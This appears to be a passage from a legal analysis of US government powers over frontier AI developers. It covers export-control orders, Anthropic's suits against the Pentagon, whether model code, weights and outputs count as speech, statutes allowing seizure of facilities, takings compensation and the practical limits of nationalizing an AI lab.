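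Constitutional claims also remain available. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts will not conclude that Congress meant to bar them unless it said so very clearly. But a plaintiff cannot just relabel a statutory argument as a constitutional one, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the separation of powers.

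Due process was a natural constitutional claim against the June letter because Commerce gave nobody a chance to respond. Legion could base this claim on its contractual right to use Fable. But in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, because the decision affected them only indirectly. Anthropic, which received the letter, would have had a much stronger due process claim than its customers.

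Anthropic's case against the Pentagon shows how useful the APA is to a plaintiff. The company won its APA claims over the section 3252 designation but lost its *ultra vires* claim against the president's order.

### Is a model speech?

None of the exemptions in the table bars a First Amendment claim, except perhaps the one for the president's own CFIUS decisions. Whether the claim succeeds depends on what the government restricts.

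**Source code** has the most protection. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He argued that this requirement kept him from teaching it, discussing it at conferences or posting it online. The district court agreed that his code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in 1999. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to a judge. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Mark and Scher therefore warn that no court has to follow *Bernstein*.

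*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export the printed book containing the code but not the same code in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which communicates to those who can. The ruling binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

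Under Junger v. Daley, the government can still restrict some exports of code. The Sixth Circuit said that because code also makes computers do things, the government may regulate its function if the rule serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A court applying that test would probably protect a researcher's published training code from a vague licensing rule, but might allow a narrow restriction on a finished hacking tool.

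Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. A developer could extend the comparison with a musical score, since specialists study weights to learn how a model works and publish them so that others can check their findings. The government would answer that people can learn an author's method by reading a program, but nobody reads billions of numbers to do that. The Ninth Circuit panel limited its ruling to source code because object code gives instructions to a machine. The government has the better argument when the model is commercial. It would have a harder time with a small model that a university published alongside a paper, because the weights would be part of the evidence for the paper's claims.

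**A model's answers** look like ordinary speech, but lawyers disagree about whose speech they are. Mark and Scher treat the model as a tool, so First Amendment protection belongs to the person who uses it to write. That theory fits Legion's lawyer customers well, since a brief is the lawyer's speech whatever software helped draft it. Readers also have First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

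A developer that wants protection for itself would rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws limiting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling, but the majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expressive. A developer could argue that it is also editing when it chooses training data and decides which answers to discourage. The government could quote Justice Barrett's concurrence, which questioned whether a platform still expresses anything when it leaves the choice of what to remove to an AI system. A developer often cannot predict what its model will write, which makes the answers harder to describe as the company's message.

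Lower courts have been cautious about treating AI output as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. Users currently have a stronger First Amendment claim than developers. Even users would struggle to challenge an order that covers only working attack code, because it would restrict what the code does.

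**Forced retraining** raises a different problem because the government would be making a company create something. Rozenshtein argues that if training choices are editorial, an order to remove a model's safeguards would compel the developer to express values it rejects. Anthropic told the court in California that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". It could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with messages she opposed.

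The government's best reply comes from *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools objected to a federal law that made them host military recruiters or lose funding, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said. Nobody would have thought the recruiters were expressing the schools' views. Likewise, an officer who uses Claude on a classified network is unlikely to think its target list expresses Anthropic's beliefs.

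Anthropic's own explanations could also hurt it in a free-speech case. In January 2026 Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". That explanation made the company look like a careful supplier when it fought the risk designation, but the government could quote it as evidence that the safeguards are a product specification. Anthropic's claim would be stronger against an order to make a model argue for mass surveillance than against an order to make it analyse camera footage.

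### How much judges defer on national security

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), its most recent major ruling on speech and national security, the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's sale or closure. No justice dissented, though the Court assumed that the law burdened free speech. China had the power to make TikTok's owner hand over data on about 170 million American users, and the justices gave substantial weight to the government's prediction that it might do so.

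Government lawyers will cite *TikTok* in any case about a frontier model. But Congress passed the law in that case after officials had spent years negotiating with the company, and the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. An unexplained letter from one department has much less support. The evidence about TikTok also concerned control by a foreign adversary, and no foreign adversary controls Anthropic or OpenAI.

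The justices have deferred less to the government when the dispute is over what a statute allows. They rejected the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources*. In December 2025, they also refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued, because the government had not shown that the law it cited gave him that power. The Court did not have to decide in either case whether the threat was real.

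Judges also expect officials to give a reason. The D.C. Circuit partly reversed a ruling for the Pentagon, which had labelled a drone maker a Chinese military company, because the department had stated no public rationale, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin accepted that the government is owed deference on security. But the government's only explanation was Michael's memorandum, which came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. At the meeting three days before the first action, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the model being unsafe. The D.C. Circuit majority was more deferential about the other designation.

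A developer should therefore base its case on the text of the statute and on what officials wrote at the time, rather than ask a judge to decide how dangerous its model is. Both arguments are harder to use against export controls because of the exemption from the APA. Even a court that owes Commerce no deference on the meaning of "export" may uphold the order if Commerce's mistake was not obvious.

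### How fast a court can act

Final judgments come too late to save a product. Anthropic sued on March 9, 2026, and waited 171 days for judgment in California and 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's decision. In the meantime, a plaintiff can ask a district judge for a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, or for a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case.

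To get an injunction, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm otherwise, and that fairness and the public interest favour an injunction. In Washington, lost revenue usually counts as irreparable only if it threatens the company's survival. That helps explain why Legion called its harm "existential" and said in its complaint that the order had sidelined its engineers. Anthropic would have found it harder to claim existential harm because its older models were still running.

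Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after suing. At that pace, Legion would have won one on July 10, ten days after Commerce lifted the controls. Even if Legion had sued the morning after the letter arrived, it would have won at that pace only on June 30, the day Lutnick withdrew the controls.

### How the Legion case ended

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case had ended by July 31, without a ruling on whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning".

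Because Legion withdrew, no judge decided whether lifting the order had made the case moot, that is, left nothing for a court to resolve. The government could have cited a recent precedent in its favor. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) dismissed an appeal over a Pentagon policy on noncitizens in the armed forces after the department rescinded the policy and did not replace it.

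Legion could have answered with *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the government had removed a man from its No Fly List. The Supreme Court let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back for the same reasons. Commerce had likewise withdrawn its letter without giving up the view that it could send another. Courts also make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. Eighteen days is too short, but Legion would have had to show that officials would probably restrict another model it depended on. That would have been easier for Anthropic to prove, particularly after Emil Michael threatened in October to use export controls on uncooperative companies.

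A plaintiff that drops a case for the first time can normally file it again, so Legion could still sue if Commerce sent a similar letter. Its lawyers would start with a finished complaint, which might save a few days.

### What a win achieves

Under the APA, a court can vacate an order, which cancels it for everyone, and Legion asked for this. If the APA does not apply, the plaintiff can probably get only an injunction, and the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that an injunction should generally go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. A judge might therefore have required Commerce to let Anthropic serve Legion and its Canadian developers, but left the order in place for every other customer. An injunction for Anthropic itself would have covered all its users.

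Neither remedy compensates a company for lost sales. The APA allows suits against the government for relief other than money, so a company that wants compensation needs a separate claim.

Officials who lose in court can also try again by writing a better explanation, completing a procedure they skipped, or using another statute. Anthropic defeated the section 3252 designation but still could not sell to the Pentagon, because the section 4713 designation remained in effect. If the government withdraws an order while appealing a loss, the appeals court may vacate the lower court's judgment. The D.C. Circuit did so in the case about noncitizen service members, because it saw no sign that the Pentagon had dropped its policy to avoid review.

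### Why companies comply first

A company can in principle disobey an order and, if the government prosecutes, argue that the order is invalid. Under export controls, its executives could face up to 20 years in prison if a court rejected their reading of a disputed definition. The Defense Production Act creates an equally clear incentive to obey, because section 707 protects a company from its customers' claims only if it complies.

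A developer can obey an order and still challenge it in court, but it has other reasons to avoid a lawsuit. Rivals can take its business in the meantime. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, the public radio station WNYC reported. Both companies were also preparing to go public, a bad time for an open-ended fight with a regulator. A developer may also need export licences or contracts from the same officials soon afterwards.

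The government wanted a quick end to the Fable dispute as well, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, as Rozenshtein observed. Anthropic stayed out of Legion's lawsuit and said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Three months earlier, it had sued the Pentagon within days of its designation. Anthropic may have responded differently partly because different claims were available. In March it could use the APA in California and a special review law in Washington, while in June it would have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments and an *ultra vires* claim.

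A developer that complies can still protect its legal position by stating in writing that it is acting under protest, asking which provision the order rests on, and recording its losses from the first hour. If the order imposes a licence requirement, the developer should also apply for the licence. A refusal would give it a written decision to challenge, and a licence for even a few large customers would be more useful than a judgment in six months.

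## Taking over a company or its assets

A developer that complies with a government order, even a harsh one, keeps its managers, machines and model weights. The executive needs a statute to take these away, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 after Truman seized the steel mills. No current law clearly authorizes seizing an AI developer or its weights. The closest one lets the government take over a facility whose operator has refused to fill a military order, and it might apply to a data centre.

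| Law | Trigger | What the government may take |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title II (expired) | An immediate defense need, no other source, and no way left to get the property on fair terms | Equipment, supplies and parts, and the facilities needed to make or operate them |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A supplier refuses an order for the armed forces | The supplier's "plant, mine, or other facility" |
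| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | A similar refusal, in wartime or when war is imminent | Plants able to make arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" |
| 47 U.S.C. 606(c) | War, a threat of war or another national emergency | Radio stations, and some devices that emit radio waves |
| 47 U.S.C. 606(d) | War or a threat of war | Facilities for "wire communication" |
| 16 U.S.C. 809 | The president decides that national safety demands it | Licensed hydroelectric projects |

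All of these laws require the government to pay. The U.S. Code section on hydroelectric projects could let the president take over a dam that powers a data centre, but not the data centre itself.

### The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

The requisition power in Title II of the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, as Congress first passed it, would have applied readily to chips and data centres. It would have applied less clearly to model weights, though officials could have called them a component of the equipment that runs the model. The power would probably not have helped the Pentagon against Anthropic in February 2026, because other developers were accepting the Pentagon's terms and could supply it instead.

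Title II lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to *Statement of Adam G. Levin* (Levin, 2025), testimony to Congress on the Act. The government might try to use the surviving Title I power to allocate "facilities" instead, which *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) calls "broad, if not breathtaking". An order giving the Pentagon sole use of a data centre for a year would look much like a seizure.

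The Act's history counts against that reading. In 1950 Congress put allocation and requisition in separate titles and attached strict rules on findings and payment only to requisition. If the power to allocate had already included a power to take property, Congress would not have needed Title II.

### Seizure after a refused military order

The law on refused orders, in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* section, dates from 1948 and has no expiry date. It requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. It works as follows:

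1. The president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces.
2. For an order above $25 million, the government notifies the Armed Services Committees and waits until Congress has been in session for 60 days.
3. An agency places the order and tells the supplier which law it is using.
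4. If the supplier refuses to fill the order, give it priority or make the kind of product ordered, the president may take immediate possession of the supplier's facility and operate it.

The text also lets either house of Congress block a large order during the waiting period. The Supreme Court held such one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but the notice and waiting requirements probably remain valid. Officials could avoid both requirements by placing a smaller order. Read literally, the section would then let the government seize a data centre worth billions because a company refused a $5 million order. A judge would probably look for a way to limit the seizure to what the order required.

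A developer's best defense is that the statute covers "articles or materials", while remote access to a model is a service. Congress added "services" to the allocation power in the Defense Production Act, which originally covered only "materials and facilities", but never added the word here, which supports reading this statute to exclude services. A copy of the weights that the developer delivers on a drive for a classified network looks more like an article.

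A data centre could count as an "other facility", although the neighbouring words, "plant" and "mine", suggest places that produce physical goods. The facility must also be the supplier's. If the developer rents chips from a cloud company, the developer's refusal would not clearly let the government seize the cloud company's data centre.

Even lawful possession of a data centre might not include the right to copy the weights stored there. The government could argue that the weights are like a factory's moulds, which it would need to keep production going. But the statute provides for "rental" of the facility, which suggests temporary use. A court might let officials run the model where it is but forbid them to take a copy away.

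The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section, 10 U.S.C. 4882, has no $25 million threshold and covers "products" as well as materials. It does not specify whether "war" requires a declaration by Congress, so government lawyers could try to invoke it in an undeclared conflict. They would still have to show that a data centre is a "plant" equipped to manufacture supplies.

### Wartime control of communications

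Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 has the broadest trigger, because subsection (c) applies in any national emergency that the president proclaims. The subsection doesn't cover a server in a rack, though Bullock and colleagues thought it might reach computers and servers. Processors emit radio waves within the range it covers, but the president can close or take over a device that does so only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress extended the subsection in 1951 to deal with radio equipment that might help an enemy navigate.

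Subsection (d) fits a cloud service better. The Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, and includes the equipment and services incidental to sending them. Prompts and answers travel by cable, so the government could describe the servers as incidental equipment. The developer could reply that its servers generate the answers and do not merely carry messages. The developer's argument is better, because the government's reading would also cover every office computer connected to the internet.

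The president could probably still close a data centre's network connections during a threat of war. That would take a remote service offline without giving anyone the chips or weights. The closure would have to end within six months of the threat ending.

### What the government would have to pay for

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Paying compensation does not remove the need for statutory authority, so Truman could not have made the steel seizure lawful by offering a fair price.

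If the government takes a company's machines, it must pay for them, because the Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the duty to pay covers movable goods as well as land. The owner normally receives the market value on the day of the taking. The company's customers may receive nothing for their lost orders. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year, and a buyer with a contract for some of that steel got no compensation.

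**Trade secrets.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential test data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that the right to compensation depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data. The law guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Data submitted after Congress changed the rules had no such protection.

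A developer that answered a section 705 survey under its promise of confidentiality would therefore have a strong claim if officials passed the answers to a rival, but a weak one if it had joined a voluntary program whose terms allowed sharing. The developer must also identify a real secret. Lawfare describes xAI's challenge to a California law on disclosing information about AI training, which xAI argued took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the general disclosures it required threatened any secret. xAI has appealed.

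The compensation owed for copying model weights would depend on what officials did with the copy. If they kept it secret and used it for government work, a court might award something like a licence fee. If they published it or gave it to a competitor, they could destroy most of the weights' value.

**Temporary operation.** In 1943 the government took over Pewee Coal's mine to prevent a strike and ran it for more than five months. Officials left the managers in place as government agents but made the company fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!". In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was an actual taking and that the government had to bear the losses its operation caused. Those losses came to only about $2,200 because the company would have suffered most of its losses anyway.

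A developer could lose far more if customers left while officials were in charge. It could cite *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) to help recover some of that loss. In that case, the army had taken over an Omaha laundry for several years, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the customers it lost as well as for rent.

### The price of Anthropic

Anthropic is now the easiest frontier developer to value because its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports a lower value for the same day. Both used a share price of about $97, so they must have counted different numbers of shares, roughly 18 billion and 13.4 billion.

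The company's value would also depend on the date. It fell by about $260 billion between the open and close of trading. In May, investors had valued the company at $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

The executive has very little money to buy a company or its assets. The Defense Production Act Fund, which pays for subsidies and purchases under Title III, may carry over no more than $750 million from one year to the next, as Levin explains.

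| | Lower valuation | Higher valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Multiple of the fund's $750 million limit | About 1,730 | About 2,330 |
| Share of the company that $750 million would buy | 0.058% | 0.043% |

That limit does not cap what the government might eventually pay. Court judgments against the United States are paid from the Judgment Fund, a permanent, uncapped appropriation, so shareholders who won a lawsuit would not have to wait for Congress to approve the money. But the Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit the government to spending that Congress has not funded. Under section 606 of the Communications Act, the president must also submit the compensation owed for a communications takeover to Congress for payment.

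Courts are also less likely to find authority for a seizure in vague wording when the government would owe a large amount of compensation. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that made telephone companies house competitors' equipment in their buildings. The court would not read a general statute as permitting takings that the Treasury would have to pay for. Judges would have far more reason for such caution with a $1.3 trillion claim.

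Officials could not count on lowering the price by threatening the company first. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power* (1961), the Supreme Court held that compensation must ignore any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. If the threat of seizure cut a $1.75 trillion company's value by a fifth, the government could still owe the lost $350 billion.

Whoever took over the whole company would also take on its financial commitments. Cirrone and Chu (2026) report in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that Anthropic has enormous computing contracts that it cannot cancel, some lasting decades.

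### Could the government take only the controlling shares?

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government could take over Anthropic more cheaply by seizing shares that carry control but no claim to the company's profits. A trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it appoint most of the board. A company belonging to the founders holds the Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes.

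The government could therefore gain control by taking the Class T and Class F shares, but not by buying every ordinary share. Porcaro thinks the compensation could be far below the company's full value, although a court would still have to put a price on control. If the court set that price at just 1% of the lower valuation, the government would owe $13 billion, about 17 times the Defense Production Act Fund's limit. The other shareholders would probably also sue, particularly if their shares lost value because of how officials ran the company.

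The plan's main weakness is that Porcaro largely assumes the government has the legal authority to carry it out. None of the statutes in the table covers a company's shares, so the government would need a new law. Congress could not avoid paying for the shares by taking them for the public. When Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the public should reclaim wealth that AI companies had built on human knowledge, the law professor Ilya Somin replied on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that taking half of the companies' stock without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment.

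### Staff can leave

The government cannot force researchers to stay, although it can seize the machines they use. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and the law on companies that refuse military orders leaves employment protections in force. Even in 1943, when Congress made it a crime to organize a strike at a plant the government had seized, it left individual workers free to quit.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, argues that most takeovers would fail because key researchers would leave. Much of a lab's knowledge about training models exists only in its researchers' heads. Many of the most important researchers are rich enough to leave, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements that would keep them from joining a rival. In jhallard's scenario, the decline starts when three or four senior people leave,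 and the seized model falls behind the best ones within a quarter.

The scenario is a thought experiment, since no government has seized a frontier lab. The essay's best real-world evidence is that Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still did not catch up. If Meta could not rebuild a successful team with that money, a government would be even less likely to keep one together after seizing a lab.

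But the government might not need the next model. To stop a dangerous release, it would need only the weights and the machines, and the researchers' departure might even help. It could also give the chips to another developer. For intelligence work, an existing model may be useful for months. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

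Automation also reduces the staff's bargaining power. jhallard thinks officials could control a lab where 15 executives oversee largely automated research much more easily than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. In June 2026 Anthropic said models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If they reach that point, whoever holds the weights and enough chips may also be able to build the next model.

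### Control without a seizure

The Cairo Review predicts that the government will increase its control in stages. Officials would first demand information, then set conditions on releases and users, and then draw the developer into classified work. They would consider a takeover only if all of these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

Suppose that officials used every suitable power against one developer in the same month:

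| Decision | What officials could control | What the developer would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Use of computing power | Capacity needed for defense orders | How to use the rest |
| Customers | Exports that need a licence, and dealings with blocked foreigners | Whom to serve in the United States |
| Training | Very little | The model's design and safeguards |
| Release | Some foreign access | The date of a domestic launch |
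| Leadership | Only rights that the company or its investors had agreed to | Directors and executives |

Together, these powers could make a developer's business very difficult, but they would not let officials run it. The government would need the company's agreement to control training, domestic releases or the board, and companies do sometimes agree. By November 2026 the government held shares in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control.

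Courts would normally examine the orders one at a time, because each rests on its own statute and challenges to some must go to different courts. A valid defense order stays valid even if Commerce has also restricted the developer's exports. The government also cannot combine several limited powers into a larger one. In the steel case, the majority required authority for the seizure itself, although the three dissenting justices argued that Truman was carrying out a whole body of defense legislation that depended on steel.

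It is easier to argue that a power to take over a company includes lesser powers over it than the reverse. In 1941, for example, the Justice Department concluded that the president's power to take over radio stations included a lesser power to block particular messages from leaving the country.

Congress has worried about such combinations before. In 1973, *Senate Report 93-549* counted 470 emergency provisions and warned that "taken together" they let a president rule without normal constitutional processes. This was a political warning rather than a legal ruling. Congress responded in 1976 by ending the old emergencies and setting rules for new ones.

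A court is more likely to consider several orders together when the government's motive is in dispute. Judge Lin considered three of the measures against Anthropic together when she found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a single designation and upheld it. The government can therefore best protect itself by giving each order its own reason and evidence, while the developer should use the orders' timing and the officials' statements to show a common purpose.

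The combined effect of several orders could also matter in a claim for compensation. *Pewee Coal* shows that the government can take a business without replacing its managers. If officials effectively directed a developer's daily work through such orders, a court could find a taking even if the government had never announced one.

Losing customers or profits would not be enough by itself to establish a taking. Courts usually weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, under a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, discusses TikTok's claim that a law requiring its sale or closure was a taking. The D.C. Circuit rejected that claim in 2024, partly because the company could still sell its business. A developer that kept its domestic customers would have the same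 difficulty proving a taking.
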